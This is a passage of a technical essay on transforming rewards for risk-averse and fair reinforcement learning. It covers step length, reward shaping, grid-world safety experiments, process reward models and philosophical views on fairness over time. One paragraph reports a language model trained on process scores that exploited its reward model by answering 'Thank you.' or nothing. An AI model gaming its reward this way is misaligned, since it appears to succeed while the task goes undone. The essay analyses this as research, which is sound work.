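The length of a step also affects the score, though people often choose it for reasons unrelated to risk. A robot might choose an action once a second because its motors allow it, or ten times a second after an upgrade. With f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) applied to each step, a loss of 2 spread evenly over an hour scores −6.39 if the hour is one step, −3.44 if it is two equal steps and −2.59 if it is four. As the steps get shorter, the score approaches −2, the untransformed loss.

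The agent's aversion to risk disappears too. In the table, one coin toss at the start decides whether the agent loses 2 or nothing over the hour.

| Steps in the hour | Certain loss of 2 | Fair coin, 2 or nothing | Certain loss ranked equal to the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.39 | −3.19 | 1.43 |
| 2 | −3.44 | −1.72 | 1.24 |
| 4 | −2.59 | −1.30 | 1.12 |
| 60 | −2.03 | −1.02 | 1.01 |

With one step, the agent would accept a certain loss of up to 1.43 to avoid the coin. With sixty, it would accept only 1.01, barely more than the average loss of 1. The general rule is exact. If a reward x is split evenly over n steps, its score is

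n[1 − exp(−αx/n)],

which is n times the score of the undivided reward with a coefficient of α/n. Dividing an hour into sixty steps therefore makes the agent as cautious about such losses as if α had fallen to one-sixtieth of its value.

Some losses, however, can't be split across steps. A collision happens in an instant, so its loss falls on a single step however short the steps are. For the delivery robot with α = 0.1, a step with a reward of −50 is as bad as about 860 minutes on the road if steps last ten minutes, and about 1,400 minutes if they last one. Shorter steps therefore make the robot more careful about collisions relative to delays, even though the reward for each is unchanged.

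Rapid, independent fluctuations also keep most of their penalty. Suppose an hour's reward is the sum of n coin flips, each worth plus or minus 1/√n, so that the total has a variance of 1 for every n. With α = 1, the hour's score is −0.54 for one flip and approaches −0.50 as n grows. An agent that trades on very short steps will therefore still avoid small price movements but hardly mind a steady decline, even though the decline matters more to a long-term investor because the small movements largely cancel over a year.

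Transforming the total avoids these problems because the total doesn't depend on how the designer divides the hour into steps. A designer who discounts still has to adjust γ to the step length, since 0.9 per hour corresponds to about 0.974 per quarter-hour.

### Transforming the rate

A per-step transformation can avoid the dependence on step length if it applies f to the rate of reward. For a reward x over a step of duration d, the score is

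d · f(x/d).

If the agent loses 2 over an hour in four equal steps, it loses 0.5 in each quarter of an hour, a rate of −2 per hour. Each step scores ¼ × f(−2) = −1.60, so the four together score −6.39, the same as a single one-hour step.

The repair depends on rewards accumulating smoothly, like fuel use or exposure to a toxin. A collision that gives a reward of −50 within one second has a rate of −180,000 per hour, which makes the exponential extremely large. Fluctuating prices cause a similar problem. When the coin flips above come once a minute, transforming the rate changes the hour's score from about −0.5 to about −1,155. A designer could transform only the smooth part of the reward as a rate and apply f directly to sudden losses, but would then have to decide which losses are sudden.

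The formula also assumes that the rate is constant within a step. If the agent loses the whole 2 in the first half-hour, a single hourly step still scores −6.39. Two half-hour steps score ½ f(−4) + ½ f(0) = −26.80, because the rate in the first half-hour is −4 per hour. Neither figure is correct in general, because the right interval depends on how harm builds up and fades, as it does with the workers' toxic doses. The engineer who set the robot's control frequency probably did not consider this.

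### Units and shaping rewards

The coefficient α is measured in one over the unit of reward. With rewards in dollars and α = 1, a loss of $2 scores −6.39. If a programmer switches to cents and leaves α at 1, the same loss becomes −200 and scores about −7 × 10⁸⁶. Dividing α by 100 restores the agent's original choices. An automatic change of scale is more dangerous, because if training software divides each reward by a running estimate of its spread before applying f, the agent's attitude to risk changes whenever the estimate does.

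Transforming the total has the same problem, so an α of 0.01 has no definite meaning until the designer states the unit. Even then, few users could name a suitable value in advance. Vamplew and colleagues suggest training a set of policies for different attitudes to risk, so that the user can choose by comparing how the agents behave instead of interpreting a coefficient.

Shaping rewards cause a problem that is easier to miss. Designers add them to help an agent learn when the real reward comes late or seldom. In the standard method, the designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), such as minus its distance from the goal, and adds

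γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. In a plain sum, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the potentials at the start and the end. The agent gets encouragement along the way, and its best policy stays the same.

After a per-step transformation, the potentials no longer cancel. Suppose a robot is two steps from its goal, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and there is no discounting. The direct route takes two steps, and the second step damages a floor and has a reward of −1. The other route takes one step back and three forward, and does no damage.

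| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards without shaping | 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Sum of f without shaping | −1.72 | 0 |
| Rewards with shaping | 1, 0 | −1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Plain sum with shaping | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of f with shaping | 0.63 | 0.18 |

The detour is better than the direct route both without shaping and when the robot adds up the shaped rewards. If f is applied to the shaped rewards, the robot damages the floor, because f penalises the step away from the goal more than it rewards the extra step back towards it. Rewards that record changes in a quantity have the same problem, and SEBA's quadratic penalty failed on such rewards in training. Applying f to the original reward and adding the shaping term afterwards fixes the problem for shaping, because the potentials cancel again. The direct route then scores 0.28 and the detour 2.

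Vamplew and colleagues warn that shaping may change the best policy under any nonlinear utility, and suggest treating the shaping reward as a separate objective. With a single objective and a utility function on the total, the danger is smaller. If the potential Φ is zero at the end, shaping changes every total from a given starting state s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). This shift doesn't change how policies rank under exponential utility, but it may under a utility function with a threshold, such as the bank's charge for totals below −3, because it moves some totals across the threshold. Adding Φ(s₀) back to the first reward removes the shift.

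## What happened when agents were trained this way

The most detailed training results for SFELLA, SEBA and the related functions come from *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021). Each agent learned separate Q-values for a performance objective and a safety objective. It then applied the function to each action's two Q-values, added the results and took the action with the highest sum. Most of the experiments therefore tested a value transformation, and only one applied the functions to rewards.

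### Bottles, boxes and doors

The agents moved around small grids, losing 1 for every step.

- **Breakable bottles**: the agent fetches two bottles from one end of a five-square corridor and delivers them to the other, earning 25 for each. If it carries both at once, it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one on a square in between, and a dropped bottle breaks.
- **Unbreakable bottles**: the same task, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
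- **Sokoban**: a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50. The agent can push it into a corner, which nobody can undo, or take a longer route that leaves it movable.
- **Doors**: the agent can reach its goal in ten moves along a corridor, in six by leaving doors open behind it, or in eight by closing them.

The safety reward was −1 for a dropped bottle, a displaced box or an open door. The researchers judged the agents by a separate score that the agents never saw. It was the performance reward minus 50 for each bottle left on the floor, 25 for each wall touching the box at the end, or 10 for an open door.

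The main competing method was TLO-A, which Peter Vamplew and others developed. A TLO-A agent first tries to bring safety up to a set threshold and only then considers performance. The researchers trained every agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated each condition 100 times.

The best new functions and TLO-A performed about equally well after training, so the table compares average scores over the training episodes, which reflect mistakes made while learning. The "plain sum" agent simply added its two Q-values. In the column marked "safety × 100", the researchers multiplied every safety reward by 100.

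| Task | SFELLA | SEBA | Plain sum | Plain sum, safety × 100 | TLO-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 6.05 | 1.81 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 28.71 | 28.76 | 27.42 | 27.09 |
| Doors | 4.38 | −0.48 | −0.47 | 3.95 | 3.87 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | −14.98 | −14.97 | 10.86 | 10.76 |

SFELLA's clearest win was with breakable bottles. In some runs TLO-A stopped improving around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000. The researchers think a TLO-A agent holding two bottles stayed still because it treated every move that would finish the task as too risky. A SFELLA agent always gives performance some weight, so it kept moving.

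In Sokoban SFELLA did far worse than TLO-A. Smith and colleagues suggest that this task may require getting safety right before pursuing performance.

The team expected SFELLA to cope better than TLO-A with changes in the size of the rewards, because TLO-A's threshold suits one particular scale, but the results were mixed. They multiplied the rewards for one objective at a time by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. When they rescaled safety, SFELLA did significantly better than TLO-A in six of sixteen conditions and significantly worse in two. When they rescaled performance, it did better in ten and worse in five, three of them in Sokoban.

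The plain sum with a safety weight of 100 did at least as well as TLO-A in all four tasks and came close to SFELLA wherever SFELLA did well. That weight looks good partly in hindsight, since a weight of 10 was not enough in Sokoban, but TLO-A's threshold was also tuned to these tasks.

SFELLA behaves much like a weighted sum here. An agent on course to deliver both bottles has a performance value of around 40, where the slope of SFELLA's logarithm is 1/41. The slope for safety near zero is 1, so SFELLA gives a small change in the risk of a breakage about 41 times as much weight, relative to steps, as a plain sum does. The exponential half of the function, which is meant to make the agent cautious, has little effect at these values.

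By that arithmetic, SFELLA should also have learned the safe route in Sokoban. One possible explanation is that the agent's performance values are negative early in training, before it has found the goal. At −10 the slope is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so saving steps outweighs almost everything else. Dividing the performance rewards by 100 raised SFELLA's Sokoban score to 10.86, and multiplying the safety rewards by ten raised it to 10.92. Both results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

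### SEBA and rounding

SEBA squares the safety value and makes the result negative, which assumes that safety values never rise above zero. The tasks broke that assumption because they rewarded changes in the number of violations. Opening a door gave −1 and closing it gave +1. SEBA turns an expected +1 into −1, so it penalizes closing an open door as much as opening one.

The safety rewards were also on the wrong scale for SEBA. The square of −1 is 1, so SEBA's penalty for one certain violation is the same as in a plain sum, and its penalty for a 27 per cent chance of a violation is only 0.07. This probably explains why SEBA scored almost the same as the plain sum in all four tasks. With safety rewards ten times as large, SEBA's score in Sokoban rose from −14.98 to 10.88.

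Smith and colleagues also tested whether SFELLA learned quickly because it is smooth, by rounding the Q-values before transforming them so that the function rose in steps. With breakable bottles, rounding safety values to the nearest whole number lowered the score from 6.54 to 4.08, and rounding to the nearest 100 lowered it to 1.39. Rounding performance values to whole numbers made little difference to the score (6.37), but rounding to the nearest 100 lowered it to −40.38. They conclude that SFELLA probably does well because it responds to changes across the whole scale.

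The larger drops have a simpler cause, which is that rounding turns small values into zero. A performance value of 40 rounded to the nearest 100 is zero, so the agent no longer has a reason to deliver anything. Rounding to whole numbers likewise turns a 27 per cent chance of breaking a bottle into zero, so the agent will take that risk whether the function is smooth or stepped.

### Transforming the rewards instead

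In a further experiment, the same team applied the functions to each reward instead of to the Q-values, to compare the two methods directly. Contrary to their expectations, SFELLA lost its advantage over TLO-A with breakable bottles and did much worse than TLO-A with doors. It still did better in some conditions with unbreakable bottles.

Smith and colleagues predicted that transforming rewards would make the agent more cautious about large losses, and Pihlakas made the same claim in his comment. In the test with breakable bottles, however, the agent neglected safety, both at the original scale and when Smith and colleagues enlarged the performance rewards. They call this "somewhat counter-intuitive" and suggest that the agent may have stopped exploring.

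The rewards in the task point to another cause. If an agent carrying both bottles has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one on each of the three middle squares, the chance of a breakage is 27 per cent. Carrying one bottle at a time avoids this risk but takes about 5.6 more steps on average, allowing for the extra trip needed after a breakage.

| Method | Gain from carrying both | Cost of the breakage risk | Better choice |
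|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.6 | 0.27 | Both at once |
| SFELLA on Q-values | about 0.15 | 0.31 | One at a time |
| SFELLA on rewards | 9.6 | 0.47 | Both at once |
| The researchers' score | 5.6 | 13.6 | One at a time |

A step and a broken bottle both have a reward of −1, so SFELLA turns each reward into −1.72. The exchange rate stays at one step per bottle, as in the plain sum. Transforming the Q-values instead changes that rate because the performance value is a large positive total, which the logarithm compresses. If the performance rewards are ten times as large, SFELLA turns each step's −10 into about −22,000, and the bottle's −1.72 is negligible by comparison.

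The doors task raises a further problem because some of its rewards measure changes. Closing a door takes one step, which gives a reward of −1, and restores 1 point of safety, which gives +1, so the two cancel in a plain sum. After the transformation, the step counts as −1.72 and the restored safety as only ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the agent scores higher by leaving the door open.

The comparison therefore can't show whether transforming rewards slows learning. Smith and colleagues assumed that both methods would lead to the same policy and differ only in speed. That is true when an action leads to a single, fixed reward, but these tasks last many steps, so the two kinds of agent were learning to do different things. A poor score could mean that an agent learned slowly or that it quickly learned a policy the researchers didn't want.

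### An experiment that could test both claims

A better test would separate what each agent is trained to maximise from how quickly it learns. In grids this small, researchers can calculate the best policy under each method before training. They could then count how many episodes each agent needs to come within, say, 5 per cent of the best possible score under its own method. If agents with transformed rewards took longer in most tasks over 100 runs, Pihlakas would be right about speed.

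To measure caution, the researchers could offer routes with different patterns of safety rewards and find how many extra steps an agent will take to avoid each one. They could use f(x) = 1 − exp(−αx) for safety with α = 0.5, and leave performance untransformed at −1 per step. For an agent that commits to a route at the start, the predictions are far apart:

| Safety rewards on the route | Extra steps accepted, rewards transformed | Extra steps accepted, Q-values transformed |
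|---|---|---|
| −1 at each of ten steps | 6 | 147 |
| +1 at nine steps and −5 at one | 7 | 0 |

Transforming the reward at each step should make the agent more careful about a single large loss and less careful about a steady one. An experiment that included a route with only one of these kinds of loss would be misleading about which method is best.

The test should also include random outcomes, which occur only in the bottle tasks. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding et al.) examines why methods that learn a value for each objective can fail to find the best policy when outcomes are random. Researchers would need to rule out these failures before blaming a transformation for a poor result.

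### Food, drink and gold

Rolf proposed MORE, which uses −exp(−x), for agents with several needs. It too transforms values rather than rewards. *Getting Priorities Right* (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2022) explains that the agent learns ordinary Q-values for each need and applies the exponential when it picks an action.

Smith's team compared MORE with SFELLA in a world of three squares, with food at one end, drink at the other and nothing in the middle. One resource yields 0.1 per step and the other 0.02 (the published description is inconsistent about which), and collecting either uses up some of the other. The task has no end, so they ran each agent for 20,000 steps, repeated this 100 times and examined the last 5,000 steps. The agent using a plain sum settled on a single resource. MORE and SFELLA both found a compromise and spent about the same time collecting.

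The researchers then added a square with gold, which never runs down, but collecting it uses up food and drink. With gold worth 0.1 per step, SFELLA had no clear advantage. They repeatedly doubled that amount up to 1.6, with ten runs at each value. At 1.6, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold and collected about 413 units, while MORE spent 40 steps and collected 64. SFELLA ended up with slightly less food and drink.

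MORE hardly responds to large gains because its score can't rise above zero. Once the value of gold reaches 3, all further gold can add less than 0.05 to the score. Under SFELLA, going from 3 to 30 adds 2.05. The agent trained with MORE visited the gold square less often once gold was worth more than about 0.4. A designer may want this indifference to gold if the agent needs food and drink to keep running. SFELLA suits a designer who would accept small shortages for a large enough prize.

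To balance needs over time, these agents also kept a record of past rewards in their state. Such an agent must keep receiving rewards after training, as the title of *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) indicates, and a designer may not have planned for this.

Al-Husaini and Rolf extended MORE by subtracting a constant c from the value of each urgent need, which multiplies that need's weight by eᶜ, or about 148 for their constant of 5. They rewarded agents for energy, health and visiting unfamiliar squares, and ran each agent ten times for 100,000 steps. The extended MORE agent explored widely while looking after itself, whereas an agent using a weighted sum explored too much and took unnecessary risks. In their earlier experiments (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2021), the performance of the weighted sum and two other methods depended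 strongly on the exact reward values, while a modified MORE performed adequately in every case. SFELLA's trouble in Sokoban suggests that exponentials do not always make agents this robust.

### Scoring a chain of reasoning by its worst step

In language models, researchers have used an exponential to reweight rewards during training. A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a written solution, so that a language model can learn from its reasoning as well as its final answer. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace each score rᵢ with

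rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

where T is a temperature and the sum runs over all the steps in the solution. The lower T is, the more of the weight falls on the worst step. They call this min-form credit assignment, because the new scores add up to roughly the minimum.

Suppose two introductory steps score 0.5 and 0.2, and a wrong calculation then scores −0.3. With ordinary addition, the returns from each step onwards are 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3, so training encourages the first step and discourages the other two. At T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the transformed scores are 0.0002, 0.0013 and −0.298. The return from every step is then about −0.30, so training discourages all three steps.

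Training with ordinary addition failed much as the example suggests. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, it collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Training with the min-form versions stayed stable for over 200 steps.

| Training signal | Reported average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5 |
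| Correctness of the final answer | 48.3 |
| Process scores, min-form | 49.3 |
| Process scores, min-form, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

The five scores listed for min-form alone actually average 48.3, so it ties with training on final answers. But it learned faster, needing only about 30 per cent as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. Most of the combined method's lead comes from another benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 per cent and the others 60. Cheng and colleagues report results for the best saved version of each model, which tends to raise every method's scores.

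Min-form delayed exploitation of the reward model but did not prevent it. Around training step 270, the model trained on process scores alone began to answer with "Thank you." or with nothing, and this happened in every experiment that used only those scores. Cheng and colleagues blame the reward model, which scores each step without accounting for whether a solution follows. The minimum may contribute, because an extra step can never raise it, so a model that has written one well-scored sentence cannot increase its reward by going on to solve the problem. Summing the scores has the opposite fault, since every additional step with a positive score raises the total.

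A sum of transformed rewards differs from both min-form and ordinary addition. If f(0) = 0, each extra good step still adds to the total, but with the exponential it never adds more than 1. Each step's contribution depends only on that step, whereas in min-form one terrible step removes nearly all the weight from the others. Cheng and colleagues compared min-form only with ordinary addition, so their results are evidence for concentrating on the worst step, not for transforming each reward separately.

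Min-form is a weighted average in which 1/T corresponds to α. Skalse and Abate describe a similar soft minimum over several objectives. Unlike the logarithmic soft minimum from the earlier section, min-form can fall when a step's score improves. For two steps with scores of 0 and −0.2, it gives −0.176 at T = 0.1. If the better step improves to 0.1, the result drops to −0.186, because that step loses weight faster than it gains value. The logarithmic version rises from −0.143 to −0.136.

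The minimum also ranks the four plans differently. The average worst reward is −1 for the steady plan, −2 for the lumpy plan, −1.5 for separate coins and −1 for one coin. A sum of transformed rewards ranks the last three equally, and a transformed total puts one coin last. The minimum ranks one coin above separate coins because, after one bad step, a second equally bad step doesn't lower it further. That suits a proof, which a single error can spoil, but it would not suit the company delivering meals, where every spoiled meal does further harm.

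## Whether fairness is owed to moments in time

A company that delivers meals to a different household every day has a good reason to score each day separately, because a better meal tomorrow won't help the household that got a spoiled one today. If it served the same household every day, a better meal tomorrow might make up for the spoiled one. A per-step transformation gives both cases the same score. Pihlakas described it as "fair" towards individual timesteps, but whether that fairness is an advantage depends on whether the same people experience every step.

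Fairness to time steps is easy to confuse with fairness among people whose shares build up over time. An agent is fair to time steps if it treats each step as a claimant and doesn't sacrifice one for the others. It is fair to people if, say, five customers end up with similar shares, and time then matters only because the customers have to wait for those shares.

### Time steps as claimants

Economists often judge a measure of welfare by the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle. As Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, put it, equitable redistribution should never decrease welfare. With time steps in place of people, every concave per-step function satisfies the principle. Suppose that one step has a reward of a and another a larger reward of b, and that the agent can move an amount d, no larger than the gap between them, from the better step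 to the worse one. The slope of a concave f never increases as the reward grows, so the worse step gains at least as much score as the better one loses:

f(a + d) + f(b − d) ≥ f(a) + f(b).

With α = 1, moving 1 from the good step of the lumpy plan to the bad one produces the steady plan and raises the score from −6.39 to −3.44. Even very wasteful transfers can raise the exponential score, such as taking 0.1 from a step at 0 when only 0.015 of it reaches a step at −2.

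Equal treatment also requires that the score stay the same when two steps swap rewards, and discounting breaks this rule. With γ = 0.9, step 20 has only 12 per cent of the weight of the first step, step 0. At α = 1, moving a little reward from step 0 to step 20 therefore raises the score only if step 20's reward is lower by more than about 2.1. If the two rewards start equal, the agent raises its score by moving reward from step 20 to step 0 until the gap reaches about 2.1.

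In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the economist Frank Ramsey called it indefensible to discount later enjoyments merely because they come later. A designer who agrees can set γ to 1 and fix the number of steps. Alternatively, the designer can treat γ as the chance that the process continues after each step, so that the 12 per cent is just the probability that step 20 happens.

It is harder to explain why a time step should be owed fairness at all. An engineer who makes a robot act ten times a second instead of once multiplies the number of time steps by ten, but doesn't create anyone the robot could treat unfairly. If moments matter morally, it must be because of the people or animals that live through them.

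### Parts of lives and whole lives

Philosophers have argued about whether equality applies to moments in people's lives or only to whole lives. Thomas Nagel and others have defended the complete-lives view, which compares how well each person's whole life goes. On this view, later gains can compensate for earlier losses because the same person has both.

Dennis McKerlie challenged this view in *Equality and Time* (1989). He imagined a hierarchical society whose members change places, so that everyone spends equal time at the top and at the bottom. Their complete lives are equally good, but he thought an egalitarian should still object to the inequality between them at each time. He had the same worry about old people who live in misery beside comfortable younger neighbours, even if the old were once comfortable and the young will one day be miserable.

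Someone who thinks fairness applies to complete lives can reply that comparing people moment by moment gives odd results in small cases. If two friends each need a painful hour at the dentist, booking different hours creates two hours of inequality and booking the same hour creates none, yet hardly anyone would think it fairer to book the same hour. McKerlie's cases are more persuasive because they involve years of hardship, during which a person's need is urgent whatever happened to them before.

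McKerlie's argument for equality compares different people at the same time, so it doesn't apply to one person's good and bad days. His *Priority and Time* (1997) is closer to the per-step view. It considers giving extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off when they receive them, without comparing those people with anyone. A concave f gives low rewards extra weight in the same way.

An example with two people and two periods shows the difference between equality and priority. The last column below gives the sum of f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) over the four rewards, one for each person in each period.

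| | First person | Second person | Equal complete lives | Equal in each period | Sum of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing places | 3, then 1 | 1, then 3 | Yes | No | 3.16 |
| Fixed ranks | 3, then 3 | 1, then 1 | No | No | 3.16 |
| Shared decline | 3, then 1 | 3, then 1 | Yes | Yes | 3.16 |
| Level | 2, then 2 | 2, then 2 | Yes | Yes | 3.46 |

The sum is highest in the level case and equal in the other three. A complete-lives egalitarian would object only to fixed ranks, while McKerlie would also object to changing places. A designer who wants an agent to avoid a permanent underclass can't achieve this by applying a function to each reward separately, however steep the function is.

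Part of this tie rests on what John Broome calls the separability of times, the assumption that the value of what happens at one time doesn't depend on what happens at others. Together with impartiality between the two people, it implies that changing places ties with fixed ranks, because in both cases one person has 3 and the other has 1 in every period. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome rejects separability of times because it can't account for the value of a long life. Prolonging one person's life by forty years puts the same amount of well-being at each moment as letting that person die and adding someone new for forty years, so anyone who thinks prolonging the life is better has to consider more than single moments.

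Derek Parfit gave the best argument on the other side in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He held that a person's identity over time consists in physical and psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, which can weaken over the years. If so, compensating someone in old age for a miserable childhood is a little like compensating someone else, and there is more reason to apply principles of distribution within a single life. Parfit also thought his view might give those principles less weight. The argument applies best over decades. A learning agent's steps are usually seconds or days apart, and the patient with the insulin pump is plainly the same person an hour later.

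### Shares that build up over time

When an agent distributes things among several people, whether the shares are fair also depends on when someone checks them. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to countries A and B over four months.

| Doses so far | A first, then B | Both every month |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | A 20,000, B 0 | 10,000 each |
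| Month 2 | A 40,000, B 0 | 20,000 each |
| Month 3 | A 40,000, B 20,000 | 30,000 each |
| Month 4 | 40,000 each | 40,000 each |

They define four kinds of fairness, which differ in when the check takes place:

- **Long-term fairness** depends only on the final shares.
- **Periodic fairness** combines scores from regular intervals, such as the end of every month.
- **Anytime fairness** combines scores from every step.
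- **Bounded fairness** combines scores from moments that meet some condition, such as the delivery of each further million doses.

The two vaccine plans are equally fair in the long term, but the second does better on a monthly check because the first leaves a gap of up to 40,000 doses between the countries. Checking monthly matters because people in country B can fall ill while they wait, and it would be strange to say that the first plan wronged the second month rather than those people.

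A designer still has to combine the monthly scores into one. Alamdari and colleagues list the average, the discounted sum and the minimum as options. They call using the minimum "Rawlsian with respect to time", after the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The minimum treats moments as if fairness were owed to them, and it can go wrong for that reason. If each month's score is the smaller country's total, the second plan scores lowest in its first month, when each country has 10,000 doses. The shares are equal in that month, and the score is low only because little vaccine has arrived. A designer who wants to penalise unfairness would do better to score the gap between the countries.

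Reducing each month to one score also discards the information about who was behind. Alamdari and colleagues suggest adding up, for each person, how far their share was above or below the average at every check, and then penalising the squares of these sums. Under the first vaccine plan, A is ahead of the average by 10,000, 20,000, 10,000 and 0, a sum of 40,000, and B's sum is −40,000. These sums remain even though A and B end with equal totals. If the next 80,000 doses went to B first, both sums would return to zero. Like the complete-lives view, the measure lets a period ahead make up for a period behind. That is reasonable for waiting times at a clinic, but less so for vaccines, since no later shipment compensates the people who died in the second month.

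### Why a fair agent needs a memory

An agent can't balance people's shares if it doesn't know what they already have. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an example in which the score is the product of two people's totals. From now on the agent can give them either (1, 1) or (10, 0). Considered alone, the first option is fairer, with a score of 1 rather than 0. But if the totals so far are (0, 10), the first option leads to (1, 11), which scores 11, and the second leads to (10, 10), which is fairer and scores 100.

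The same problem arises when someone has a head start. In an example from Cousins and colleagues, an agent repeatedly gives 1 to one of two people and aims to maximise the smaller of their expected returns. If the two people start level, it should choose each with probability ½. If the first person begins with an extra 2 and γ is 0.9, it should choose that person only 39 per cent of the time, which gives both an expected return of 5.5. Cousins and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell whether an action is fair without knowing the whole policy and where it started. This is a serious difficulty for any method that judges each step by itself.

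Alamdari and colleagues restore the usual mathematics by adding a memory to the state. They prove that a finite memory is enough only when the measure of people's shares takes finitely many values and a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can work out the value by reading the history one step at a time. A finite memory can record who received the last doughnut, but it cannot hold a running total that can grow without limit, although an agent can store a running total when episodes have a fixed length.

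Storing totals makes learning slow, because the agent meets any given combination of totals only rarely. The paper's algorithm, FairQCM, therefore learns from imagined experiences as well as real ones. After every real step, it works out the reward and the new totals for several other starting totals. It can do this because the agent's memory has no influence on the customers. If customer 2 was at the counter and took a doughnut when the totals were (3, 2, 4), the same would have happened at (4, 2, 4). This method could also help an agent that transforms its own total, which faces the same difficulty.

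In the main experiment, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut offered to an absent customer goes to waste. The agent earns nothing at a step where it wastes the doughnut. Otherwise, it earns the sum of ln(1 + n) over the customers, where n is the number of doughnuts a customer has had so far. FairQCM scored higher than agents that stored the totals but didn't use imagined experiences, and higher than a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember.

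The other experiment simulated a bank that lent to two groups of two people over 40 steps. Members of one group began with a 50 per cent chance of repaying and members of the other with a 90 per cent chance. At each step the bank's score fell by the difference in the number of loans the two groups had received. FairQCM again did best, and every method reached the required profit margin of 10 per cent. These are very small populations, and a bank with thousands of customers could not store every combination of their totals.

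The doughnut score also shows that checking at every step doesn't treat the steps equally. Before discounting, a doughnut received at the first step counts towards all 100 scores, while one received at the last step counts towards only one. Early doughnuts therefore matter more, which makes sense if waiting is bad for the customers but not if the aim is to be fair to moments.

### Letting the past fade

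Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, keep the memory small by letting old shares fade. If uₜ is what a person receives at step t, the remembered share is

Zₜ = γₚZₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where γₚ is a discount factor for the past. With γₚ = 0 the agent remembers nothing before the present step, and with γₚ = 1 it remembers everything. For any value below 1, Z can never exceed the largest possible single share divided by 1 − γₚ. At γₚ = 0.9 the limit is ten times the largest share, and a past share loses half its weight in about 6.6 steps. At 0.99 the limit is a hundred times the largest share, and the half-life is 69 steps.

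Kumar and Yeoh use an example with two people, Alice and Bob, to show why forgetting might be fair. An agent has one unit to give at each step and always gives it to whoever has received less. Alice is alone for the first ten steps and receives every unit, and then Bob joins. An agent with a perfect memory gives Bob the next ten units. Kumar and Yeoh think this could be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from Bob while he was away. If the agent instead discounts past rewards with γₚ = 0.9, Bob gets five units in a row before Alice gets another.

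To test learning, they had an agent distribute two resources at each step among ten people, two of whom consistently had high needs and so gained more from each resource. They trained it with PPO for a million steps, in episodes of between 100 and 10,000 steps. The agent with a perfect memory did well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. The agents with fading memories kept learning at every length. The best value of γₚ was 0.9 for raising the product of everyone's shares and 0.99 for raising the smallest share.

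Kumar and Yeoh attribute the perfect memory's poor performance to the growing number of possible totals. But the agent used a neural network, and such networks often learn badly from input values in the thousands. Dividing the totals by the number of steps might have improved the perfect memory's performance, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

The moral case for forgetting is weaker than the practical one. Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological research suggesting that people discount distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily, but this doesn't show that they are right to do so. If past neglect is forgotten, a health service that neglected one district for ten years could wait until it no longer owed the district anything. As Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge, a full memory is especially relevant in long-term healthcare and education funding, where past disparities need correcting.

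### Equal treatment at every step

Another approach is to require fairness at each step and let the agent pursue its own reward within that limit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a lender maximises its total expected reward under one of two rules. Demographic parity requires it to approve the same proportion of each group at every step. Equal opportunity requires this only among qualified applicants.

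The lender doesn't know in advance how applicants will respond to its decisions, so it breaks the rule to some degree while it learns. Deng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, both the violation and the lost reward have upper bounds that shrink roughly in proportion to k^(−1/3), where k is the number of episodes. Halving these bounds therefore takes about eight times as many episodes. In a simulation based on American credit scores, with eight steps per episode, their method produced smaller violations for a given reward than a method that added a penalty for unfairness to the objective.

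Fairness at every step does not guarantee fairness over the whole episode. Suppose the lender obeys the equal-opportunity rule at both steps, approving 20 per cent of qualified applicants from each group at the first step and 80 per cent at the second. If three-quarters of one group's qualified applicants apply at the first step, but only a quarter of the other's do, the groups' overall approval rates are 35 per cent and 65 per cent respectively. Deng and colleagues describe an overall measure that would detect this difference, but leave it to future work.

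The rules also don't account for what happens to individuals. A lender that approves half of each group at every step satisfies demographic parity even if it approves the same people every time. Detecting this would require a record of each person's past loans.

### Fair chances and fair outcomes

When returns depend on chance, it also matters whether welfare is computed before or after taking expectations. Suppose that a fair coin gives one of two people 2 and the other 0, and that welfare is the geometric mean of their returns, the square root of the product. Each person expects 1, so the welfare of the expected returns is √(1 × 1) = 1. But one person gets 0 however the coin lands, so the expected welfare is 0. These two values are the scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns of the first section, with people as the objectives.

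| | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare of returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 each for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Coin decides who gets 2 | 1 | 0 |
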